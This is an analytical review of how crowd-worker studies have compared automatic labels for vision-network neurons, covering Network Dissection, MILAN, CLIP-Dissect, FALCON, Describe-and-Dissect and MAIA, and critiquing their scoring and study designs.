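# Human comparisons of automatic labels for vision neurons: Network Dissection, MILAN, CLIP-Dissect, FALCON, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA

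## How vision neurons get labels and how people are asked to judge them

In automatic neuron labelling, a program writes a short description of what one unit inside an image-recognition network responds to. It is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their answers. Researchers first labelled units by hand, looking at the pictures that activated a unit most strongly and writing down what those pictures had in common. This gives good descriptions but takes far too long for a network with thousands of units. Since 2017, several research groups have published programs to automate the work, and they have often used votes and ratings from paid strangers to support the claim that a new program beats the older ones.

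### One neuron and its labels

Most of the networks in question are convolutional. Each layer has a set of filters, and each filter slides across the whole image and produces a number at each position. The output of one filter is a channel, and "neuron" in this literature usually means a channel, as *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) explains in a footnote. A neuron's output for an image is therefore a grid of numbers, called its activation map, with high values where the image matches the filter. To rank images, researchers reduce the map to a single number, the neuron's activation for that image, usually by taking the mean over all positions and sometimes the maximum. The choice matters because a small, intense spot in the map gives a high maximum but a low mean, so one neuron can have two rather different sets of strongest images.

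Researchers run a set of images, called the probing dataset, through the network and record the neuron's activation on each one. The images that activate the neuron most are its top-activating images, and nearly everything described below starts from them.

In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) probed neuron 223 in Layer 1, an early stage of the widely used image classifier ResNet-50. They used the training images of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The paper gives the labels that four methods produced for this neuron, which are shown below with the labels for two other neurons from the same set of examples.

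| Neuron in ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, neuron 223 | veined | Neon green | green | green-themed imagery |
| Layer 1, neuron 13 | black | Nothing | darkness | dark-themed imagery |
| Layer 2, neuron 311 | striped | Brighter areas in objects | wicker | animal and human portraits |

For neuron 223, three of the four labels mean the same thing but differ in length, and only "veined" has a different meaning. Neuron 311 shows a more typical problem. Its four labels have almost nothing in common, and there is no known correct label to check them against. Only neurons in a classifier's last layer have known correct labels, because each stands for a named class. For neurons in earlier layers, people have to look at the images and judge the labels.

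### Matching a neuron to a list of concepts

Network Dissection is the oldest of the six labellers. To build it, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) first merged five image collections into one dataset, Broden, which covers 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels are assigned to individual pixels, so Broden records which part of a photograph is cat and which is sofa, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

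The method then treats the neuron as if it were a crude detector for each concept in turn, and measures how good a detector it would make. It runs every Broden image through the network and finds the value that the neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions. It stretches each activation map to the size of the image and keeps the region above that value. This gives a mask $M$ for the neuron, to set against Broden's own mask $L$ for the concept. The score is the intersection over union:

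$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

The score is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in either, with both counts summed over the dataset. It ranges from 0 for masks that don't overlap to 1 for identical masks. If the score is above 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector for the concept. If several concepts pass, the one with the highest score becomes the label.

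A threshold of 4 per cent is strict for common concepts. The neuron's mask covers only about 0.5 per cent of the pixels, so a concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent of them cannot reach 0.04, even if the neuron's mask lies entirely inside it. This makes colours that are common across the dataset less likely to be chosen as labels, and may partly explain why neuron 223 was labelled "veined" although green is among Broden's eleven colours. The output is always a single Broden term, sometimes with a tag for its category ("black-c" for the colour black), so Network Dissection cannot name anything that Broden lacks.

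CLIP-Dissect does not use pixel labels. It uses CLIP, a pair of OpenAI networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors. OpenAI trained them to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so the product of an image vector and a text vector measures how well the words fit the picture. Oikarinen and Weng compute this product for every image in the probing dataset and every word in a concept set, normally the 20,000 most common English words. They also record the neuron's mean activation on each image. They then choose the word whose pattern of fit across the images is most similar to the neuron's pattern of activation.

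Plain cosine similarity between the two patterns did this badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron. Their preferred measure, SoftWPMI, scores a word $t$ as

$$\log \prod_{x} \left[ 1 + p(x \in B)\,\big(p(t \mid x) - 1\big) \right] - \lambda \log p(t)$$

where $B$ is the set of images that strongly activate the neuron. Each image $x$ belongs to $B$ with a probability between 0 and 1, so there is no sharp cut-off. An image that certainly does not belong contributes a factor of 1 and drops out of the product. One that certainly does contributes $p(t \mid x)$, the probability of the word given the picture according to CLIP. A word therefore has to fit nearly all of the strong images, since one bad fit drags down the whole product. The last term favours words that fit few images in general over words that fit anything.

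The method outputs one word. It is far more flexible than Network Dissection because users can swap in another concept set or image collection without annotating either. But averaging the activation map discards where in the image the neuron responded. If the neuron responds to a collar and the collar is always on a dog, the method cannot distinguish the collar from the dog.

FALCON attempts that separation. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) applies it mainly to a network's final representation, the list of numbers that other programs reuse for their own tasks. A "neuron" here is therefore one number in that list and has no map of its own. FALCON collects the images on which the number is high and crops each one to the part that matters, using GradCAM, a technique that traces an output back to the regions of the image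 that drove it. For each crop, CLIP finds the five best-fitting captions in LAION-400m, a huge collection of captions from the web. FALCON breaks these captions into nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases. A word's score on one image is the CLIP fit of the best caption that contains it, or zero if none does, and its overall score is the average over the images.

In the worked example, the strong images show komondors, large white dogs with coats like mops. The top words are "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). "White" and "dog" are accurate but not very useful, because many white dogs don't activate this neuron strongly. So FALCON also finds images that resemble the strong ones on all the other numbers in the representation but have a below-average value on this one. It captions those too and removes any word that appears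 in both groups. This eliminates "white" and "dog" and leaves "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded" as the label.

Kalibhat and colleagues label only neurons that more than ten images activate strongly enough, which leaves roughly a fifth of a typical representation. Any comparison of labels on FALCON's neurons therefore uses fairly clear cases.

### Writing a description from the strongest images

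The other labellers compose their text. MILAN, introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022), learns to do this from descriptions written by people. Hernandez and colleagues took about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models and gathered the 15 images that activate each neuron most, with masks showing the regions of high activation. For each set, they asked three crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, what the regions had in common. They then trained two models on the resulting 60,000 descriptions. One estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would write description $d$ for the set of regions $E$. The other estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ regardless of the neuron.

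The most probable description tends to be a dull one, because people write things like "similar patterns" about all sorts of neurons. MILAN therefore looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information, $\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$, which rewards text that is likelier for this neuron than for neurons in general. In its pure form this produced broken English, since it also punishes ordinary words like "the", so Hernandez and colleagues scale the second term down:

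$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d)$$

They have the first model propose 50 likely descriptions and keep the one that scores highest on this formula.

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, MILAN labels one neuron "grass around animals". The neuron is in a network that classifies scenes, and it responds to grass only where there are animals nearby. Some invented numbers show how this label can score higher than a vaguer one. "Similar patterns" might have a probability of 0.01 for this neuron and 0.01 for any neuron, which gives a score of about −3.7. "Grass around animals" might be less likely for this neuron, at 0.004, but very rare in general, at 0.00001. Its score is about −3.2, so MILAN chooses it.

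MILAN writes phrases in the style of crowd workers describing masked image patches, which is presumably why it labeled a neuron that responds to darkness "Nothing". The usual complaint about the method is that it depends on one set of human descriptions, so it may do worse on networks and images unlike those in its training data.

Describe-and-Dissect chains together existing models without training any. It first crops the most active regions from the images that activate a neuron most strongly, then adds these crops to the probing dataset. Bai and colleagues also keep the uncropped images, because crops alone can hide a concept that belongs to the whole scene. For example, one neuron's crops show only blue, while the full images show water.

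Next, BLIP, an image-captioning model, writes a caption for each top-activating image or crop. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, shortens the captions and writes a label of one to five words for what most of them share. It repeats this to produce five candidate labels. The instructions to GPT include two sample answers, "multicolored textiles" and "red-themed scenes". The second has clearly influenced labels such as "green-themed imagery" and "dark-themed imagery", which follow the same pattern.

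The last step tests the five candidate labels. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes ten pictures for each label, and all fifty go through the network under study. If a label is right, its pictures should activate the neuron strongly. The method ranks the fifty pictures by activation and averages the squared ranks of each label's best five, so a lower average is better. It then orders the labels by this average and assigns them multipliers from 4 for the best to 0 for the worst. A label's final score is its multiplier times the average CLIP similarity between its generated pictures and the neuron's original top images. The method outputs the label with the highest score, which is a short and rather polished phrase.

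The test can only choose among the five candidates, which all come from captions of images that strongly activate the neuron. Images that activate it moderately don't affect which candidates are available.

### An agent that runs its own experiments

Of these methods, MAIA departs most from a fixed procedure. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) give a language model that can process images (they use OpenAI's GPT-4V) a set of programming tools and instruct it to find out what a neuron does. One tool fetches the 15 images that most activate the neuron from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Another generates new images from a text prompt, and a third edits existing ones as instructed, for instance by putting antelope horns on a horse. The agent can test the neuron on any of these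 images and get back its activations, along with copies of the images that show where the activation was highest.

MAIA writes a short Python program, receives the results, revises its hypothesis and repeats. It usually begins with the top-activating images. If these suggest that the neuron responds to bow ties, MAIA might generate images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child to test whether the wearer matters, or replace the bow tie with a plain shirt to see whether the activation drops. To reduce confirmation bias, it can ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V that has not seen the earlier experiments to describe the images. Rott Shaham and colleagues still list confirmation bias, and conclusions drawn from too few samples, among the mistakes that a human supervisor has to catch.

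MAIA outputs a longer description of the neuron's behaviour and a short label. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs a compact variant of MAIA on smaller models, with much the same tools. Its prompt also calls for a description followed by a label, and instructs the agent to conclude after 25 rounds.

A rater may see a single word from Network Dissection or CLIP-Dissect, a list of keywords from FALCON, a phrase from MILAN or Describe-and-Dissect, or something close to a sentence from MAIA. Studies can hide the name of the method but not the form of its output. A sample screen from Bai and colleagues shows "blinds", "grid", "Red and white colored objects" and "monochrome patterns" as labels for the same ten pictures. These labels differ in length and in how specific they are, and a vague label is harder to get wrong. A rater's choice alone doesn't show whether fit, length or specificity decided it.

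### Four ways to ask

The simplest task is to accept or reject a single label. Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and asked whether a given phrase described most of the patches. FALCON produces a list of keywords, so Kalibhat and colleagues had people mark each word as relevant or not. A labelling method does better on this task when people accept more of its output, but an acceptable label counts as much as a better one. For example, "animal" and "komondor" can both be accepted for the same pictures.

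Bai and colleagues showed workers a neuron's ten top-activating images and asked them to rate how strongly they agreed that a label accurately describes most of the images, from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). A labeller's mean rating is the average over all workers and neurons, so a labeller wins if people agreed more strongly with its labels on average. Because each label gets its own score, two can tie for the highest. The ratings also depend heavily on what each worker takes "agree" to mean.

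In another format, workers see the competing labels together and must choose the best one, so they cannot declare a tie. A labeller's vote share is the percentage of choices that go to its labels. With four labellers, random clicking would give each 25 per cent. A win means only that people preferred a label to the others on the screen, and all of them may be poor. The lead in votes also doesn't measure how much better the labels are. A labeller with much better labels may have only a narrow lead, while one whose labels are slightly better on every neuron could get every vote from attentive workers.

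When judges choose between only two labels, the task is a two-alternative forced choice, and chance is 50 per cent. Rott Shaham and colleagues used a version of this task with artificial neurons, which they built out of image-detection software so that they knew in advance what each one responded to. Judges saw the true answer in words, such as "tail", next to two descriptions, and chose the description that matched it better. They were comparing texts, so they did not have to work out from photographs what the neuron responded to.

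The last task hardly looks like an evaluation of labels at all. In the study by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, the worker gets an image and a concept, say "lizard", and marks whether the image contains it. Whether "lizard" is a good label for some neuron is not the worker's problem. The researchers settle that afterwards, by calculating the Pearson correlation between the neuron's activation $a_i$ on each image and the presence $c_i$ of the concept in it:

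$$\rho = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \sigma_c}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images in the probing dataset, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. The score rises when an image contains the concept and activates the neuron more than average. It falls when an image contains the concept but activates the neuron less than average, as happens when a label is too broad, and when an image without the concept activates the neuron strongly, as happens when a label is too narrow. A win means that the concept's presence correlates with the neuron's activation across the whole probing dataset, including images that activate the neuron weakly. Ratings and votes on top-activating images cannot show this, and Oikarinen and colleagues argue that such judgments measure only recall, the share of a neuron's strongly activating images that the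 label fits.

The task requires a label that works as a yes-or-no question about a single picture. "Green" works fairly well, but "brighter areas in objects" is true of almost any photograph. If a worker says yes to every picture, the answers have no variation to correlate.

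## Automatic labels set against human-written ones: Network Dissection and MILAN

Network Dissection was the first of the six labellers to have its output judged by people. Bau and colleagues had raters accept or reject its labels alongside phrases that humans had written for the same neurons. Five years later, MILAN's developers also used human-written descriptions as their standard, but they measured the match by computer. When Bai and colleagues reused that standard, a single meaningless word scored higher than every labeller they tried.

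### Yes or no on fifteen images

The 2017 study used AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, named conv1 (nearest the image) to conv5, in a version trained to recognise kinds of place, such as kitchens and coasts. The human phrases came from a 2015 paper on the same network, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. For each neuron, three people had looked at the top image patches, written a short phrase and stated their confidence in it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe the study more fully in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, including how one phrase was chosen for each neuron. It was the most common phrase if the writers agreed, and otherwise the phrase whose writer was most confident.

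Raters on Mechanical Turk then judged whether the chosen phrase was valid. Bau and colleagues removed the 494 of 1,376 neurons whose phrase failed, and call the other 882 "interpretable". For each of these, raters saw the 15 images with highlighted patches and voted yes or no on a phrase. A second group of raters judged the human phrases, so nobody was repeating an earlier verdict. Raters saw human and automatic labels in random order, with no sign of their origin.

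| Layer | Interpretable neurons | Human phrase accepted | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Raters accepted about 83 per cent of the human phrases and 58 per cent of the automatic labels, averaged across layers and weighted by the number of neurons in each. Bau and colleagues call the automatic labels comparable to human ones at the highest layer, which is generous, because the gap at conv5 is 20 points, the same as at conv2. The conv5 result looks better mainly because both scores are higher there. Bau and colleagues attribute the 45-point gap at conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures matched only a minority of conv1 neurons well.

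Zhou and colleagues also split the results by type of concept, and the differences support the vocabulary explanation. Pooled over the five layers, raters accepted 65 per cent of the automatic labels on object neurons, against 84 per cent of the human phrases. The figures were 51 and 85 per cent on colour neurons, and 48 and 82 per cent on texture neurons. Even at conv5, raters accepted only 39 per cent of the automatic labels on texture neurons, against 96 per cent of the human ones. Broden's texture labels apply to whole images and don't mark where the texture is, so an overlap score is of little use for them.

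Network Dissection came out ahead in three small groups: four scene neurons in conv2, nine material neurons in conv4 and 21 scene neurons in conv5. It led by one neuron in each group.

Some of the overall gap comes from the study's design rather than from worse labels, because the design favoured the human phrases in two ways. The comparison included a neuron only if raters had already approved its human phrase, with no matching filter for the automatic label. The human writers had also worked from top patches, the same kind of evidence the raters saw, whereas Network Dissection chooses its label by overlap across the whole of Broden, so a label can have the best overlap across thousands of images and still look odd beside the top 15.

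One group of raters had approved the human-written phrases, but the next group still rejected about one in six. An automatic labeller could hardly be expected to reach 100 per cent on this task, so the human score of 83 per cent is a more sensible ceiling for judging Network Dissection's 58.

An automatic label can also differ from the human one without being wrong. For one conv4 neuron, the human phrase was "horizontal lines" and the automatic label was "crosswalk". For another, the human label was "windows" and Network Dissection's was "chequered". Both labels in each pair could easily fit the same patches. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) sorts earlier evaluations by what they measure and classes this one as roughly a test of recall, which a broad phrase can pass as easily as an exact one.

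### The same check on an image generator

*GAN Dissection* (2018) repeats the exercise on a network that generates pictures of living rooms. For each of 512 neurons in one layer, five to nine workers described the highlighted patches in one or two words. For 201 neurons, at least half of the workers gave the same word. The automatic method was a relative of Network Dissection that took its pixel labels from a segmentation network, a program that outlines objects in pictures. It produced a confident label for 154 of the 201 neurons. The label matched the workers' word in 104 cases, and most of the others differed only slightly in how specific they were, such as "ottoman" for "sofa".

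A second round of raters then judged both sets of labels. A majority accepted each of the 201 human labels and 149 of the 154 automatic ones. The acceptance rate for automatic labels is far higher than the 71 per cent at conv5, but it excludes the 47 neurons without a confident label. One of these neurons responds to letterboxing, the white bars above and below a picture, which the segmentation network has no label for. If a missing label counts as a failure, the automatic method succeeded on 149 of 201 neurons, or 74 per cent. The neurons were also easy to label, since half of the workers had chosen the same word for each.

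One of the five rejected labels is an early documented case, from 2018, in which the choice of images decided which label people thought was right. Raters had seen each neuron's 20 top-activating images, while the program had counted concepts over 1,000 images. This neuron's top 20 mostly showed highlighted sofas, so people wrote "sofa". Over the larger sample the neuron responded mostly to ceilings, so the automatic label was "ceiling". Raters marked that label as inaccurate, although it is arguably the better account of what the neuron usually does.

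### MILAN's score against written descriptions

MILAN's developers had a much larger set of human descriptions to compare against, called MILANNOTATIONS, which they had gathered from workers as training data. The neurons came from two copies each of AlexNet, the larger classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator BigGAN, plus DINO, a vision transformer (a network built without convolutions). Workers had to summarise everything inside the highlighted regions in one sentence, and the instructions warned that the regions "might show several different things". Each description took about 30 seconds, and workers were paid eight cents for it.

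In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN on every network except one, had it label the neurons of the missing network, and measured how similar its labels were to the workers' descriptions. They used BERTScore, which matches each word in one text to the most similar word in the other, using vectors from a language model, and averages the similarities. They scored labels the same way for Network Dissection and for Compositional Explanations, a 2020 method by Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas that joins concepts from a fixed list with "and", "or" and "not". A fourth column in their results gives the scores of plain captioning, which is MILAN without the term that penalises common descriptions. The last column below gives the average similarity between descriptions by different workers.

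| Network and training images | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Plain captioning | MILAN | Between workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .01 | .24 | .34 | .38 | .25 |
| AlexNet, Places | .02 | .21 | .31 | .37 | .27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | .01 | .25 | .27 | .35 | .21 |
| ResNet-152, Places | .03 | .22 | .30 | .31 | .17 |

MILAN scored highest on all four networks, but the study and its appendices report no human judgement of MILAN's labels against any others. Workers picked the best of several captions for two neurons only as a test to qualify for the task. Later, other research groups collected votes between MILAN and its rivals, and the MAIA study added a comparison with expert-written labels.

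The scores reflect writing style as well as accuracy. MILAN and the plain captioner both learned from descriptions that workers on the same platform had written under the same instructions. Leaving the tested network out of training stops them from memorising its neurons, but they still learn how such workers write. On three of the four networks, the plain captioner closed more than half of the gap between Network Dissection and MILAN. Compositional Explanations was at the greatest disadvantage because its logical formulas read nothing like a worker's sentence, so its near-zero scores are weak evidence of whether the formulas were true.

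Hernandez and colleagues ran a later version of Network Dissection than the one Bau and colleagues had tested. This version takes its pixel labels from segmentation networks, and Hernandez and colleagues removed the texture words from its vocabulary. They give the segmentation networks' larger vocabulary as one explanation for why its one-word labels beat the formulas from Compositional Explanations, which used a smaller fixed dataset. The formulas also tended to be complicated, which made them less precise.

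The last column of the table should have caused some concern, because MILAN's labels were more similar to the workers' descriptions than those descriptions were to each other on every network. Network Dissection's single-word labels were too, on both copies of ResNet-152. Part of this may be an artefact, because BERTScore normally keeps the best match when there are several reference texts, while agreement between workers is an average over pairs. But it seems more likely that MILAN writes something close to the average description than that it describes these neurons better than the people who supplied its training data. Its labels average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the workers' descriptions, and use about 1,000 different words, compared with the workers' 4,600.

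Hernandez and colleagues present the scores mainly as a sanity check on the models inside MILAN and say they are not direct evidence of its usefulness. They also report that MILAN generalized to new kinds of network, scoring .34 on the vision transformer after training only on convolutional networks. But *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) reports uneven performance when a text generator trained on MILANNOTATIONS with one network's features is used to explain another network.

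### One word for every neuron

Bai and colleagues used MILANNOTATIONS because it was one of the few resources with something close to correct answers for neurons in the middle of a network. They randomly selected 103 neurons they considered reliable from the four intermediate layers of a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. A neuron qualified if CLIP's text network gave two of its three descriptions similar vectors, with a cosine similarity above 0.81. They ranked images by maximum activation to match how Hernandez and colleagues had picked them. The version of MILAN they tested had learned from networks trained on Places365.

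They compared the labels with the workers' descriptions using CLIP cosine, BERTScore, and the cosine between vectors from mpnet, a language model that encodes whole sentences. As a baseline, they gave every neuron the label "depictions".

| Measure, averaged over layers | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect | "depictions" | Between workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP cosine | 0.7698 | 0.7390 | 0.7766 | 0.7864 | 0.7884 |
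| mpnet cosine | 0.1391 | 0.1970 | 0.1089 | 0.2496 | 0.1215 |
| BERTScore | 0.8472 | 0.8368 | 0.8489 | 0.8541 | 0.8482 |

(These BERTScores are much higher than the earlier ones, almost certainly because Hernandez and colleagues used a rescaled version of the measure.)

On CLIP cosine and BERTScore, Describe-and-Dissect came first, MILAN second and CLIP-Dissect third. On mpnet cosine the order was reversed. There is no obvious reason to trust one measure over another here, and some of the margins are tiny. Describe-and-Dissect led MILAN by 0.0068 on CLIP cosine and trailed it in Layer 3. A researcher who had picked one measure in advance could have reported either order, depending on the measure.

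"Depictions" usually came first and had the best average of any label on all three measures, although a word that carries no information about any neuron should come last by a wide margin. In Layer 4, the deepest of the four layers, Describe-and-Dissect beat it on CLIP cosine (0.7825 to 0.7820) and on BERTScore (0.8539 to 0.8475).

Bai and colleagues blame noise and disagreement among the workers, which they think lets generic descriptions score well. A little geometry makes the mechanism clear. Suppose the three descriptions of a neuron become vectors $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, all of length 1, and the label becomes a vector $d$, also of length 1. The label's average cosine with the descriptions is

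$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} d \cdot a_i = d \cdot \bar{a}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the mean of the three. The score is therefore highest for a label that points towards the middle of the descriptions, even if no worker wrote anything like it. Let $s$ be the cosine between any two of the descriptions. A label that copies one description word for word scores $(1+2s)/3$, and a label pointing exactly at the middle scores $\sqrt{(1+2s)/3}$, which is higher unless $s = 1$. With the mpnet agreement of 0.1215, the two values are about 0.41 and 0.64. Real text may not reach the exact middle ("depictions" got only 0.25), but the less the workers agree, the more a label gains by moving that way.

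Three workers described one ResNet-152 neuron in MILANNOTATIONS as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three may have been right about the pictures. The label "brown snakes" would match one description perfectly and the other two poorly, while a label like "objects" would be moderately close to all three.

The figures for agreement between workers show that similarity to their descriptions is a poor measure of label quality. A fourth worker who described these neurons as carefully as the first three should score about what the existing descriptions score against each other. On mpnet cosine that is 0.1215, which is below MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and the constant label "depictions". On BERTScore the fourth worker would score below "depictions" and, narrowly, below Describe-and-Dissect. The worker would come first only on CLIP cosine, by 0.002 over "depictions",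 and Bai and colleagues had selected the neurons for high agreement on that measure. Since two of the three measures would rank a constant word above a careful worker, this comparison can't settle which of the three programs writes better labels.

Bai and colleagues also call the dataset unreliable as a ground truth for comparing methods, though they had some incentive to keep it because their own method beat both rivals on two of the three measures. The result also weakens the earlier case for MILAN. Hernandez and colleagues did not include a constant word among their baselines, so their scores don't show how much of MILAN's lead over Network Dissection came from better labels rather than more generic ones.

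### What the descriptions are still good for

The project page for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* states that MILAN's dataset was gathered to train the labeller. This partly answers these objections, because disagreement between workers does less harm in training data. If one worker writes "brown snakes" and another "long, thin objects", both belong in MILAN's estimate of what people would write, and nobody has to decide which is correct.

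They could also object that 103 neurons are a small part of the 3,904 that workers described in that network, and that workers agreed with each other less on the two copies of ResNet-152 than on the other five networks. This reply is weaker because Bai and colleagues had already kept only neurons on which two workers roughly agreed.

The scoring seems partly at fault. Plain similarity doesn't penalize a label that fits every neuron equally well. An alternative score could measure how much closer a label is to the human descriptions of its own neuron than to those of other neurons. "Depictions" would then score about zero because every neuron gets that label. MILAN similarly penalizes common descriptions by subtracting $0.2 \log p(d)$ from a description's score. It is unknown whether MILAN would win under the alternative score, but the "depictions" result doesn't rule out that the human descriptions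 contain enough information to compute it.

Hernandez and colleagues argued that a labelling tool should ultimately be judged by what people can do with it. In one demonstration, they trained a small classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner, then tested it on pictures with random names. MILAN's labels mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points, from 58.8 per cent. They chose the number 13 by looking at the test results, but choosing a number without them still gave a gain of 3.1 points. Deleting neurons by the same procedure without regard to their labels gained less than one point, so the labels helped to identify neurons that reduced accuracy.

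That task needed only one broad category. Bai and colleagues ran a harder test on Layer 4 of ResNet-50, using labels to find neurons for particular classes of object or scene. For each class name in three other image collections, they picked the neuron whose label was closest in meaning and measured how well its activation separated pictures of that class from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, neurons picked using MILAN's labels scored 0.59 on CIFAR-10, 0.65 on CIFAR-100 and 0.65 on Places365. Those picked using Describe-and-Dissect's labels scored 0.70, 0.74 and 0.71. Bai and colleagues suspect that MILAN's labels are too generic to identify the right neuron because of the noisy descriptions it was trained on.

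## Votes for the best of three labels: FALCON, MILAN and Network Dissection

In 2023, Kalibhat and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose the best label from FALCON, MILAN and Network Dissection for each of 115 neurons. FALCON received 86.40 per cent of the votes, MILAN 13.47 per cent and Network Dissection 0.12 per cent. MILAN's developers never asked people to choose between its labels and a rival's.

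### Two groups of pictures and three options

Each task on Mechanical Turk showed two groups of images. Group A contained images that strongly activate a neuron, cropped to the relevant part. Group B contained similar images that activate the neuron only weakly. Workers chose which of three sets of concepts best described Group A but not Group B.

In one of the paper's examples, a neuron responds to ambulances seen from the side, and its weak images show other vans and vehicles. "Van" would describe Group A well enough, but it would also describe Group B, so a careful worker should prefer FALCON's label, which includes "ambulance" and "side".

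To qualify, workers needed more than 500 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90 per cent. Kalibhat and colleagues do not state how many workers judged each neuron or which network the 115 neurons came from. There must have been at least 800 votes, or about seven per neuron, because Network Dissection's share of 0.12 per cent is impossible with fewer. If the total was close to 800, Network Dissection got one vote.

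FALCON's lead is too large to be explained by chance. Votes on the same neuron are not independent, since an obviously good label will attract most of them. But even if the workers had all agreed on every neuron, leaving only 115 independent results, the margin of error on FALCON's share would be about six percentage points.

Network Dissection's share of the votes looks oddly low. If one vote in fifty had been a random click, those clicks alone would have given the method about 0.7 per cent. Either the workers were unusually careful or the screening removed the careless ones. Kalibhat and colleagues checked workers' reliability on a few tasks with poor sets of concepts, rather than with explicit control questions, and paid only after checking. They do not explain how they identified a poor set or whether they discarded the votes of workers who failed. If the poor sets were mostly Network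 Dissection's, the check could have removed votes for that method.

Network Dissection's labels may have been correct even though almost none were voted the best of the three. When raters in the 2017 study judged each label on its own, they accepted more than half of them.

### FALCON's words judged on their own

The vote doesn't show whether FALCON's labels were good or only better than two poor alternatives, but a companion study gives some evidence. Workers saw Groups A and B again with FALCON's six top-ranked words for the neuron, and three workers judged each word's relevance. Kalibhat and colleagues count 84.23 per cent of the words as relevant.

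They give the total as 600 words, but their percentages fit a total of 558, six for each of the 93 neurons in their plot of agreement between workers, with 470 words judged relevant. The same percentages imply that workers accepted the top-ranked word for 88 of the 93 neurons and the sixth-ranked word for 72. So the ranking has some value, and a typical list of six contains about one word that people reject. All the workers accepted words like "garden spider" and "car wheel", while none accepted "netherlands".

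The scoring rule was lenient. A word counted as irrelevant if at least 65 per cent of the workers, meaning two out of three, chose it. According to the paper's main text, workers marked the related words, but according to the results caption they marked the unrelated ones, and only the caption fits the rule. A worker who clicked nothing would therefore have counted as judging all six words related.

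The average overlap between workers was 79 per cent, but much of this could be due to chance because most of the words were relevant. Two people who each accepted a random 80 per cent of the words would agree on 68 per cent of them.

Kalibhat and colleagues also report recall, which they define differently from other papers in this literature, as the share of the relevant words that appear among FALCON's first few. Recall necessarily reaches 100 per cent at six words because workers judged only FALCON's own six words, so a good word that FALCON had missed could not lower the score.

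This study makes it unlikely that FALCON won the vote with labels that people thought were bad. It doesn't compare the three methods, because nobody judged MILAN's or Network Dissection's words in the same way.

### Where the 73-point lead could come from

The biggest problem with the vote is that its question matches the way FALCON builds a label. FALCON deletes words that also describe the weak images, and workers had to avoid labels that fit those images. FALCON was the only method with access to the weak images workers would see in Group B. MILAN uses only the strong images. Network Dissection's overlap score penalises a concept that appears where the neuron is inactive, but it is calculated on Broden's photographs.

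Images that strongly activate a neuron cannot, on their own, show that its label is too broad. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, give the example of a neuron that responds to cartons. If cats often sit in the cartons, a method that uses only strongly activating images may label the neuron "cat". They keep FALCON's idea of contrasting similar images but call its deletion of words brittle, because deleting a partly relevant word may make the rest of the label less accurate.

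Kalibhat and colleagues present the contrast as an improvement on earlier methods, and it may well be one. But they report no vote without Group B, so we can't tell how much of the lead would remain if workers considered only the strong images.

The options also differed in length, with several keywords for FALCON and one concept for Network Dissection. Kalibhat and colleagues defend the longer format by arguing that a neuron can respond to several attributes at once, but they did not control for length in the vote. Extra words give a worker more chances to find something that fits or something wrong. A vote on FALCON's top word alone would have been a fairer comparison with Network Dissection.

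A smaller vote in the paper's appendix gives a rough idea of what happens when both labels have the same format. For 91 neurons, workers chose between two versions of FALCON. The standard version took its captions from LAION-400m, and the other used captions written by BLIP-2, a captioning model. The standard version won by 58.12 per cent to 41.8, a lead of 16 points, compared with FALCON's 73-point lead over MILAN in the main vote. The lead may have been smaller just because BLIP-2 is a strong captioner. But a smaller lead would also be expected if the keyword format and the contrast step accounted for much of FALCON's lead in the main vote.

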